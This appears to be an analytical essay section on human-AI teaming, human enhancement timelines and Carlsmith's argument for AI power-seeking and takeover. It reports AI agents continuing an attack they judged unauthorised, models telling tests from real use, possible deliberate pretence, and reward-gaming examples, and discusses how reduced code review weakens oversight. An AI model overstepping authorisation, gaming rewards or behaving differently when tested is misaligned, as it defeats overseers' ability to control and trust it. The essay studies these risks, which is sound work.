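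A more modest version of the view needs no new hardware. If AI improves smoothly, people who use this year's systems are never far behind next year's, and they can use the older systems to check the newer ones. Existing companies and governments would stay in charge throughout. This works as long as people still contribute something to the arrangement.

### When a pair beats the machine

A person with AI usually does better than the same person without it. Researchers call this augmentation. To keep pace with AI, the pair must also do better than the AI alone, which researchers call synergy. Without synergy, anyone who cares only about the result would do better to use the AI alone.

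Suppose a person and a machine answer the same set of questions. Let h be the share that only the person gets right, and m the share that only the machine gets right. Whenever they disagree, the pair must decide whom to follow. If it follows the person in a fraction q of the h cases and a fraction f of the m cases, then:

pair's accuracy = machine's accuracy + q·h − f·m

A person and a machine working together beat the machine alone only if they gain more right answers by following the person than they lose by wrongly overruling the machine. The person must therefore know something the machine doesn't, and the pair must be able to tell when that knowledge applies. Suppose only the machine is right on 30% of the questions and only the person is right on 1%. Even if the pair always follows the person on that 1%, it loses the whole gain if it overrules the machine on one in 30 of the questions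 that only the machine gets right. As machines improve, the share of questions that only the person gets right shrinks and the share that only the machine gets right usually grows, so people have to become increasingly careful about when to intervene.

The formula leaves out answers that neither the person nor the machine would have reached alone, which are more common in open-ended work. But people may also overestimate how much they know that the machine doesn't. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that human and machine judgements can go wrong together because both rest on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions.

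### What happened in chess

Chess players have tested human–machine teams for longer than anyone else. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997 and became interested in playing with computers as partners. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) wrote that the aim was to reach the highest level of chess ever played by combining the best of human and machine.

Between 2005 and 2008, a series of "freestyle" chess tournaments let players use computers however they liked. The blog post *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* reproduces a passage from Kasparov's essay that describes one of these events. A strong player with a fairly weak laptop was too good for Hydra, a chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs using three computers won the tournament. They beat grandmasters because they were better at getting their machines to look deeply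 into the right positions. In the formula's terms, they had a high q and a low f.

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared freestyle games with games that computers played alone in the same years. He ranked about 1,700 performances by how often the moves matched those of a stronger, later program, and freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places. When he ranked them by average error size, the teams did slightly worse than the computers. The teams' advantage was probably real, but smaller than Kasparov's account suggests.

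The human contribution lasted longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers. Jon Edwards, the 32nd world champion, describes how it disappeared in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In one game, the chess programs of the time rated castling highest, which kept an extra pawn but led to an endgame the opponent could draw. Edwards instead played a rook move whose benefit lay too far ahead for the programs to calculate, and he won. A person could still add something useful 20 years after Deep Blue, since in 2017 Edwards beat the Russian champion with another idea that he had found himself and then checked by computer.

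Programs built on neural networks then removed most of these opportunities. Edwards won his title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. In the next world final, which ended in August 2025, 126 of the 136 games were draws, and the other ten were wins only because one of the players had died (Tani 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

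These players all had strong programs, so the draws do not directly compare a team with a program playing alone. Good play in chess also tends to produce a draw, which leaves little room for anyone to improve the result. Research has no obvious ceiling like this, so people might remain useful there for longer. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a review of chess research, describes a boundary between the jobs where a person adds something and those where the machine does as well alone, and this boundary moved as the programs improved.

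Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, found that a much weaker chess player can in principle still help a stronger one. He paired Leela, a program far stronger than any human, with Maia, which imitates human play. The pair had plenty of room to do better than either program alone, provided something chose well between their moves. But a neural network he trained to make that choice did it better than a chess expert. AI may therefore replace people in choosing between suggested moves as well as in finding them.

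### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) is the largest review of older systems. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The review gives effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

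Teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23. They beat the better partner by 0.46 when it was the person, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI.

In one group of experiments, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the team 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the team 69%. If people's mistakes with the reviews were unrelated to the AI's, people would have been right on about 15 of the 27 reviews in every hundred that the AI got wrong, so a team that always knew whom to follow would have scored about 88%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust themselves, which would explain why the team did worse than the AI alone on the reviews.

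Newer systems have not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers with little human involvement. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that included AI working alone, teams fell short of the better partner by 0.35. This loss looks larger than in the 2024 review, but the margins of error overlap and the studies are almost all different. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the exact figures may change. Because peer review is slow, most of the studies also predate today's best models.

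Better teamwork might recover some of the loss. Teams did better in the 2026 review when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, but in over 95% of the cases in the 2024 review, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same papers and found tentative evidence that people and AI worked better together when people learned how their decisions had turned out. Most of the studies didn't provide that feedback, whereas the freestyle chess players had years of wins and losses to learn from.

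The experiments also leave out work that AI cannot yet do alone, because there is no solo AI performance to compare with. AI research is an example, since Claude did none of Anthropic's work without people in August 2026. People are still essential there, but the experiments give little reason to expect this to last once AI can do the whole job better.

### More code, fewer extra products

Software companies provide the best evidence from real work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study counted pull requests, the sets of code changes that developers submit for checking before they go into the product. Active developers averaged 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

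Some of that rise would have happened anyway. When He and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone, they estimated a 1.46-fold gain. They treat this as an upper bound on typical gains because the company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. In older code, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

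*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is a larger study, based on more than 100,000 developers, of how much of the extra code becomes software that people can use. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI coding tool produced about 17 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits (saved batches of changes), but they worked on 1.5 times as many projects and put out 1.3 times as many releases. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer, Musolff and Yang examined, but total use of new apps did not.

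The likely reason is that people still do the later stages, such as checking code and preparing releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If the two count equally, output at one stage is:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the work that AI supplies and H is human effort, and both start at 1. If H stays at 1, doubling A raises output by 21%. Making A infinite raises output by only 26%, because the people at that stage can't handle any more work.

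This supports the merging view in one way, since AI's output is worth much less without people. But it also means the team works at close to human speed. An AI system that could do the later stages too wouldn't have this limit, so every employer has a reason to hand those stages over to AI.

### Review as a bottleneck and a safeguard

The company that He and colleagues studied handed much of its code review over to AI. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to check. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

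Code quality did not visibly suffer. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and fixes did not become noticeably more common after AI-written code. But these measures don't capture damage that builds up slowly, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair.

People paid less attention in other projects too. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot* (2026) covers, 79% of the accepted changes that people had made with AI received no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations, many of them AI developers, and found that reviewers wrote fewer comments per line on all kinds of code, including code with no trace of AI. Human-written code still got a review about 80% of the time, so reviewing declined less than the attention reviewers gave.

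Someone who needs an hour to check a code change can approve about eight a day, however fast AI writes them. A company that wants more has to let some changes through unread. But review also teaches colleagues what the code does and gives someone the chance to reject it. If an AI system pursued something its owner didn't want, a careful reviewer would be among the few people who could notice. Skipping review to save time can therefore also remove the control that makes working with AI a partnership.

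Some work is much easier to check than to do. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, so a person can safely use a proof that they could never have found. Checks like this would let people supervise far more AI work than they could read. They help less with choosing what to work on, or with judging a plan whose results will take ten years to appear.

### The cyborg horse

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope of keeping pace. On their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they compare an augmented human competing with superintelligence to a cyborg horse built with 1908 technology competing with a Model T Ford. They grant that a horse with enough machinery could in principle keep up with a racing car, but argue that engineers would have fast cars long before fast cyborg horses, even if they had started on the horses 20 years before the first mass-market car.

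One argument that people could not keep pace with AI is that a machine can use any improvement a person can. If an implant let someone control ten computers at once, an AI system might control a million, and do it ten thousand times faster. This is a strong argument against people permanently matching superintelligence, and it fits what happened in chess. But it assumes that the human ends up adding little, which is not yet true of a researcher working with Claude.

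The comparison is less convincing about control. Kasparov made a related point about comparing computer chess to footraces after the invention of the car. Cars do not help anyone run faster, he wrote, but chess computers do improve human chess. A driver still decides where a car goes, despite being far slower than it.

People own AI systems and can choose to build ones that need human direction, or not to build some at all, whereas horses neither owned cars nor had a say in whether they were built. But a company that keeps people in charge may lose customers to one that doesn't, and an owner who can no longer judge a system's work is in a weak position to correct it. Only a small minority of people own the leading systems. An employee whose work AI can do is more like a working horse than a driver, because working horses lost their place when their owners found machines more useful.

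Yudkowsky and Soares still want people to pursue human augmentation, though not as a substitute for halting AI research. They think smarter humans might help find a way through the arrival of AI. Those humans would not need to match AI to do this.

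## Which is likely to come first

For human enhancement to matter first, enhanced people would have to be trained adults before general AI arrived. Genetic methods would first need research, safety trials and legal approval, and then the children would have to grow up. No one can date these stages precisely, but rough estimates are enough to compare with the forecasts for general AI.

### From the laboratory to a working adult

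Research on making human eggs from stem cells is advancing, though slowly. The Californian company Conception announced in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that it had turned blood cells into stem cells and then into early human eggs, which still have to mature. Katsuhiko Hayashi had produced healthy mouse pups from eggs made this way in 2016, so reaching an immature human egg took another ten years. Raj (2026) reported in *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells* that Conception's chief executive said a lot of work remained before the company would consider clinical trials. Hayashi estimated in 2025 that usable human eggs and sperm would be available in about 2032, with safety trials and changes in the law still to come.

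In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge estimated how long a mass programme of human enhancement would take to contribute to science. It would use eggs and sperm made from stem cells, artificial wombs, cheap DNA sequencing, much larger genetic studies and reliable editing of many variants at once. None of these was ready for use on that scale, and he knew of no animal that had developed from fertilisation to birth in an artificial womb. He expected wide deployment to take 15 to 30 years. The children would need at least 20 more years before they contributed to science, and then some time to solve anything. He put the total at 40 to 50 years or more, which means 2065 to 2075 at the earliest. His figures for deployment and growing up add up to 35 to 50 years, so the upper end of his total leaves no time for the scientific work.

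Millidge guessed that producing each child would cost about $100,000, roughly the price of IVF and a surrogate mother today. At that price, a trillion dollars would pay for ten million children, about as many as are born in China each year. He warned that the guess could be wrong in either direction. The process would make and test far more embryos than IVF does, but automation could remove most of the surgery, and artificial wombs would replace the surrogate. The figure also leaves out the cost of raising and educating the children.

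Cost is unlikely to stop a small programme. Five thousand children would cost $500 million at Millidge's price of $100,000 each, or $5 billion if the true price is ten times higher. A small programme also would not need artificial wombs, so it could start sooner than the mass programme he described.

Widespread enhancement would take much longer. A commenter on the essay *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence* pointed out that the births in any one year are few compared with the existing workforce, and that most are unplanned or to parents without access to IVF. Even in rich countries, IVF accounts for only a few percent of births. Parents are also cautious about new reproductive methods, especially ones that might have side effects. For these reasons, the effect on the whole population would probably be spread over decades. This delay matters much less if a few thousand gifted researchers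 would be enough for enhancement to matter.

The years of growing up are the hardest to shorten. Millidge notes that most historical geniuses, even the prodigies, made their major contributions in their twenties or later, and he doubts that better genes would save more than a few years. A commenter on *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen's appeal for support from the effective altruism movement, estimates 20 to 25 years from birth to active research. If a safe method were ready for a small group in 2040, the children born using it would start research between 2060 and 2065. No method exists yet, but even an enhanced child born in 2027 would not turn 20 until 2047.

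### The chance that AI takes longer

Suppose that general AI has the same chance h of arriving each year, provided it has not arrived already. The chance that it has still not arrived after T years is:

chance of no general AI = (1 − h)^T

This is like throwing a die once a year and asking how long it takes to get a six. The table gives the results for several values of h. Its last column shows how much the chance of being in time would rise if enhanced people could finish their work in 40 years instead of 50.

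| Yearly chance of general AI | Even odds of arrival within | No general AI after 20 years | No general AI after 40 years | Gain from finishing in 40 years instead of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 67% | 45% | 8 points |
| 3% | 23 years | 54% | 30% | 8 points |
| 5% | 14 years | 36% | 13% | 5 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 12% | 1.5% | 1 point |
| 20% | 3 years | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01 points |

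A small change in the yearly chance of AI taking control makes a big difference over 40 years. If that chance is 5% a year, enhancement has about a 13% chance of arriving in time, but at 10% a year it has only about 1.5%.

A constant yearly chance is a simplification that probably makes long waits look too unlikely. If AI developers had still not built general AI by 2045, that would be evidence that the problem was harder than people thought, and the chance for 2046 should be lower than today's. Suppose someone is undecided between a yearly chance of 20% and one of 2%, and gives each view equal weight. A constant yearly chance of 11%, the average, would leave only a 1% chance that general AI had not arrived after 40 years. But that chance is 45% if the 2% view is right and almost zero if the 20% view is right, so this person should put it at about 22%.

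In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, as Lifland and colleagues reported. That implies a chance of about 24% a year up to 2030, falling to 13% a year from then to 2035. Halstead was forecasting a narrower milestone than general AI, and his group has since moved its dates forward. But a falling yearly chance makes sense for general AI too, particularly because companies cannot keep multiplying their computing power by four or five every year for decades.

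### What ten years would be worth

Benson-Tilsen uses the same calculation to argue that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even if AI will probably come first. If enhanced people would make the world safe from AI in 50 years, and an earlier start brings this forward to year 40, the benefit is the chance that AI arrives in between:

(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

At 5% a year, the difference is 12.9% minus 7.7%, or about 5 percentage points. At 10%, which he calls extremely aggressive in his *FAQ*, it is still about 1 point. He thinks reducing the risk of human extinction by even one percentage point is very valuable.

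The benefit of hurrying is greatest when the yearly chance of general AI arriving is about 2%. It shrinks at higher chances because AI is then likely to arrive before both dates, and at lower chances because enhanced people are then likely to be in time either way. So the case for hurrying is strongest for someone who expects general AI around the middle of the century.

The calculation also assumes that general AI will cause a catastrophe unless enhanced people finish their work first, and that their work is certain to succeed. Both assumptions inflate the result. If the chance of catastrophe and the chance of success were each 50%, the 5 points would fall to a little over 1. Saving ten years is also ambitious, and Benson-Tilsen accepts that some people will find it implausible.

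His earlier and more detailed model, in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), spreads the success over time. Once a method of enhancement exists, nothing happens for 20 years. The enhanced people then have to work through ten successive stages of alignment research, which take two years each on average. Having the method in 10 years instead of 15 reduces the risk by 1.8 percentage points at 5% a year, and by 3.1 points at 3% a year.

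In the same model, the overall chance of success is low. If the method is ready in 10 years, the enhanced people finish before AI arrives about 8% of the time when the yearly chance of its arrival is 5%, and 22% of the time when it is 3%. The plan may still be worth funding, but nobody should rely on it.

### Treating adults instead

An adult treatment avoids the wait for children to grow up, so it could take 20 years longer to develop than an embryo method and still help just as soon. But Benson-Tilsen doubts that adult treatments would arrive sooner, partly because testing them is slow. His *FAQ* adds that the methods for raising a child's expected intelligence are almost identical to those for avoiding inherited disease, so parents, doctors and investors will pay for much of the work whether or not they care about IQ. Brain implants, brain editing, cell transplants and drugs share less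 of their research, and he expects each to have a small market.

He also thinks that genetic enhancement has a clear path to a large effect and that no adult method does. Suppose an adult treatment would be ready in 25 years, while an embryo method would be ready in 15 and the first children born from it would be working in 35. If general AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the adult treatment has a 28% chance of being ready before general AI arrives, and the children have a 17% chance of working before then. The adult treatment is therefore the better choice unless it is less than 60% as likely to succeed as the embryo method.

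Benson-Tilsen may well be right that it falls below that level, since nobody has yet raised an adult's intelligence by close to 30 points. But the 60% threshold depends on AI being some way off. If general AI is likely within 15 years, almost all the remaining hope for enhancement lies with adults, because an embryo in 2027 will still be at school then.

### Which forecast to use

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports slower timelines. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065. The superforecasters'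 median date was 2047.

The chance of AGI by 2050 is then roughly half of 80%, or 40%. This is approximate because the two medians may come from different people. A child born in 2030 would be 20 in 2050, and so would have about a 60% chance of reaching adulthood before AGI. For a child born in 2045, which is more realistic given the state of the research, that chance falls to about 40%. These figures are close to what a constant 2% chance of AGI each year would give, the level at which hurrying is worth most.

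Forecasters who expect faster progress give very different answers. Lifland and colleagues, for example, put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Inc. Russia reported in November that Hassabis's colleague Shane Legg had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

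Someone who gives general AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, and a 5% chance in each later year if it has not yet arrived, should put the chance of no general AI at about 16% by 2050 and 7% or 8% by 2065. The panel's figures are about four and five times as high, respectively. The choice between these forecasts affects the result more than any plausible change in the biology.

Recent experience suggests that the panel underestimates AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In the panel's own survey, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end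 of 2026. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

But the panel was forecasting when AI could do whole jobs, not benchmark tasks. Under its definition, AGI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than the charts suggest. The length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the fast forecasts implied. Experts could therefore have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and still be roughly right about when it will be able to do nearly everyone's work.

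General AI is also an easier target than the panel's AGI because it only has to match skilled people. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the Oxford researcher's list of common errors includes using the same words for different things and forecasting what "could" happen instead of what will. The second is a fair warning about the AI Futures figures, which describe the fastest technically feasible course.

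The panel probably expects general AI too late, and the fastest forecasts rest heavily on a few months of data from one company. Giving the two views equal weight leaves about a 38% chance of no general AI by 2050, and 24% by 2065. On those figures, AI is likely to come first, with odds of about three to one if the first strongly enhanced adults start work in 2065. These odds are far below the near-certainty with which people often state the claim.

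### How far AI could speed up the biology

AI could make enhancement arrive sooner, although the two timetables have been independent so far. Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to correct inherited diseases in embryos, is already testing gene editors designed with AI's help, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on their book's website, that narrow AI tools can speed up medical research without anyone building general AI.

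AI can suggest which molecules to test or which laboratory recipes to try next, but eggs still take time to mature. Inc. Russia made this point about physics, chemistry and biology, where AI is speeding up theory but not experiments. Proving that a method produces healthy children also requires following some of them as they grow.

For example, a programme might need 10 years of laboratory work, 5 of trials, 20 for the children to grow up and 5 of research by the enhanced adults, 40 years in all. If AI made the laboratory work ten times faster, the total would fall to 31 years. If it also made the adults' research ten times faster, the total would be 26 and a half. It could never fall below 25, because the trials and the childhood would take as long as before. If general AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, cutting the total from 40 years to 31 raises the chance of finishing first from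 13% to 20%.

Even this is too generous, because the yearly chance would not stay at 5%. An AI system that could do ten years of biology in one would already be close to general AI, so most of its help would come when little time was left to use it. A gain from specialised tools, such as those that design proteins, is more believable because they can improve without bringing general AI much nearer. AI could speed up adult treatments more than embryo selection, since a smaller share of their timetable is fixed.

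The commenter on *New cause area* suggests building a safe, aligned AI first and letting it develop enhancement. That might well be the quickest way to get enhanced people, but unenhanced people would have to solve alignment on their own, and enhancement would arrive after the danger it was meant to reduce.

### A biological intelligence explosion

Enhanced people could also speed up enhancement. *The biological intelligence explosion* applies I. J. Good's idea to humans, with cleverer geneticists finding better ways to make people clever, and their successors doing the same. In its scenario, researchers alter dozens or hundreds of genes in their own brains, perhaps within a couple of decades, and use each gain to find the next.

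If the method works only on embryos, the process could hardly be explosive, because smarter geneticists would still have to wait for the next generation to grow up. If the first group were born in 2040 and each group needed 25 years to grow up, train and improve the method, the third would be born in 2090. Repeated selection in a dish would produce more genetic change at each step, but it would not produce smarter geneticists any sooner. One commenter on *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence* therefore expected at most one great leap.

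Treating adults would shorten the cycle, but the brain has physical limits. The essay suggested cheap food would let people run a brain that used ten times as much energy. A reader replied that such a brain would need about twice as much blood as the heart normally pumps to the whole body, and would have to get rid of the extra heat and waste. The author accepted that this might be a problem.

Enhanced people might also decide that machines are easier to improve than brains. Readers of both essays expected this to happen after only modest gains, and thought the enhanced people would build an AI that soon overtook them. Early success with enhancement could then make general AI arrive sooner. Much would depend on what the enhanced people wanted, since they might both understand the danger better and be more able to create it.

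### What could change the order

Advances in neuroscience could also speed up AI, as critics of brain emulation warn. Millidge concludes that enhanced humans transform the world before machines do in only a narrow range of futures. His argument is much weaker against embryo selection, because a polygenic score can work without anyone knowing how the brain thinks.

Biological enhancement has the best chance of coming first if AI is delayed for a long time. Millidge thinks current methods could stall before they reach general AI, or strict regulation could hold them back, but he considers both unlikely. A stall would also have to last for decades, since a five-year delay would hardly help someone who had not yet been born.

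Benson-Tilsen concludes that one more year of a deliberate pause in AI development helps as much as getting enhancement one year sooner. If governments stopped all progress towards general AI for ten years, an enhancement programme that took 40 years would face only 30 years of risk. If the risk is 5% a year, the programme's chance of finishing in time would rise from 13% to 21%. At 10% a year, it would rise from 1.5% to 4%.

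## From greater ability to a sudden takeover

AI will probably overtake people before strongly enhanced humans can help, but greater ability doesn't by itself give AI control. Ministers direct scientists who are cleverer than they are, and people control phones that can beat them at chess. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large group of experts wrote for governments, names two requirements for losing control of AI. Some systems must be able to undermine human control, and some must use that ability, either because someone designed them to or because of a technical fault. Fast progress makes the ability more likely but leaves open whether any system would use it.

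A common argument is that humans decide what happens to chimpanzees mainly because humans are more intelligent, so more intelligent machines would decide what happens to humans. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls this suggestive but far from conclusive. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled them, and that a single human without tools or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people choose how to train AI.

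The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Human brains have hardly changed in thousands of years, yet people with modern technology can alter the climate. They therefore want safety work to focus on keeping AI systems from gaining power, by limiting access, monitoring the systems and using the fail-safes engineers build into other dangerous machinery.

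The distinction is sound, but people can rely on it for safety only while AI systems lack access to the technology that confers power. Much of that technology now runs on computers, and companies are connecting AI to it because a connected system is more useful. Once AI has that access, whether it would take control depends on whether any system would try and whether people could stop it.

### Carlsmith's six steps

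Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divided the argument for catastrophe into six steps. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, business strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve. A system could fit this description without being general AI, because it needs to excel at only some of these tasks.

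| By 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps hold | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
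| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. A takeover might not do that, so Carlsmith's estimate for takeover alone is higher, at 5.4%.

Because the figures are multiplied together, changing one changes the total in proportion. Raising the probability that safe systems are much harder to build from 40% to 80% would bring the total to 10%, while lowering it to 10% would bring the total to 1.3%. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for every step, the totals ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate steps.

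Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also make a conclusion look too unlikely. If someone is reluctant to call any step nearly certain, each added step lowers the final probability further. It is also hard to estimate a later step as if the earlier ones had already happened. The 40% for humans losing power has to be what someone would believe after seeing AI do a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith acknowledged both problems and would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip a step.

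His 65% for building such systems looks low now. Replacing it with the combined forecast of about 76% for general AI by 2065 would raise the total to 6%, and even 100% would raise it only to 7.9%. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about how the systems would behave and whether people could resist them.

### Planning towards goals

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Katja Grace (2022) doubts that very capable systems will have goals in the dangerous sense. Businesses want systems that get things done, which takes some planning. But "goal-directed" can describe anything from a competent assistant to a machine that subordinates everything to one outcome, and demand for the first does not show that anyone will build the second. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow adds in *Instrumental Divergence* that most existing technology does its job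 without wanting anything, though he sets this doubt aside for the sake of argument.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered that her objections either have replies in existing work or don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument. Carlsmith's version already assumes only that AI systems plan, not that they maximise anything. He left a 20% chance that planning would be of little use because collections of specialised programs could do the work. Companies have since built agents that plan for hours at a time, so his 80% for this step now looks too low.

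It is less clear whether such an agent would have any aim beyond its current task. An agent without one has little reason to seek lasting power.

### Goals that differ from ours

Developers cannot write out everything they want from an AI system. They reward behaviour that looks good in training, and the system may learn something slightly different from what they intended. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (David Thorstad, 2026) collects examples. One agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomato plants low, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

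Thorstad accepts that such faults will continue but thinks they are much too small to lead to a takeover. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but almost harmless. To threaten humanity, a system would have to give far too little weight to people losing power, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed that loss. He argues that no known example of misalignment comes close to this, and that many come from very simple systems.

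Grace also thinks the gap between AI's values and ours might be small. Image generators learned to draw convincing faces although nobody could write down exactly what makes a face look right, so AI might learn human values equally well. But an image generator produces a typical face, while an AI that plans searches for the plan that scores highest. If its model of human values is slightly wrong, a search through millions of plans will tend to find those that exploit the error.

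Modern language models understand instructions much better than the agent with the bucket. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can recognise what people would object to, but weaker evidence about what it would do. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess, which would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their working notes that attacking another company was probably unauthorised, and then carried on.

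Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary caution to catch most bad goals. An AI system would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone gave it important ones, and a system that took instructions absurdly literally would soon fail. This safeguard is weaker if systems behave well only when they recognise a test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now tell tests from real use more often than before. Carlsmith thought deliberate pretence was possible but required fairly specific conditions, since the system would have to care about what happened after its release and avoid detection. He also expected testing to reveal many faults and companies to fear the consequences of ignoring them, which is partly why he gave this step a probability of only 40%.

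### Whether almost any goal leads to power

A system with strange goals would threaten few people unless it had a use for power. Instrumental convergence is the argument that it would have one, and Nick Bostrom's version is the best known. Whatever an agent's ultimate goal, it is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps its present goals, becomes more capable and gains resources. Bostrom concluded that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue these things.

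Gallow objects that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to seek it, because he values the time it would take and might fail. An AI system whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

To test the general claim, he imagined a superintelligence with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and calculated which choices it would make more often than chance. It tended to choose options that left less to luck, preserved its desires and gave it more choices later. He found no such general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, so his results support Bostrom's fear only weakly. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025)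 disputes even the tendency to preserve goals. It argues that an agent that has dropped a goal isn't irrational to stop pursuing it, because the agent no longer has that goal.

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) had reached a more worrying result. They defined the power an agent has in situation s as:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total reward the agent would get by following its best plan from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The average is over all the goals the agent might have. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count, and the factor in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. Turner and colleagues proved that, under most ways of assigning rewards, a situation that leaves more futures open gives at least as much power as one that leaves fewer. For example, if an agent can end up in any of four states,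 one of which is being switched off, and each is equally likely to be the one it values most, it will prefer to keep running three times in four.

Thorstad answers by supposing that developers replace the off switch with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. The states might be 97 different ways of counting sheep. If agents have only three other states to choose from, the same reasoning implies that 97 in 100 would go to Dreamland, so people could make AI safe by telling it about these states. If the reply is that a sensible agent would see that the 97 states are much alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents would do.

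His main objection is about how far an agent will go to get money or power. Most people want money, but few rob banks and almost nobody seeks to rule the world. Someone who could get away with robbing a bank might still refuse because they also care about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without trying to wipe out every rival.

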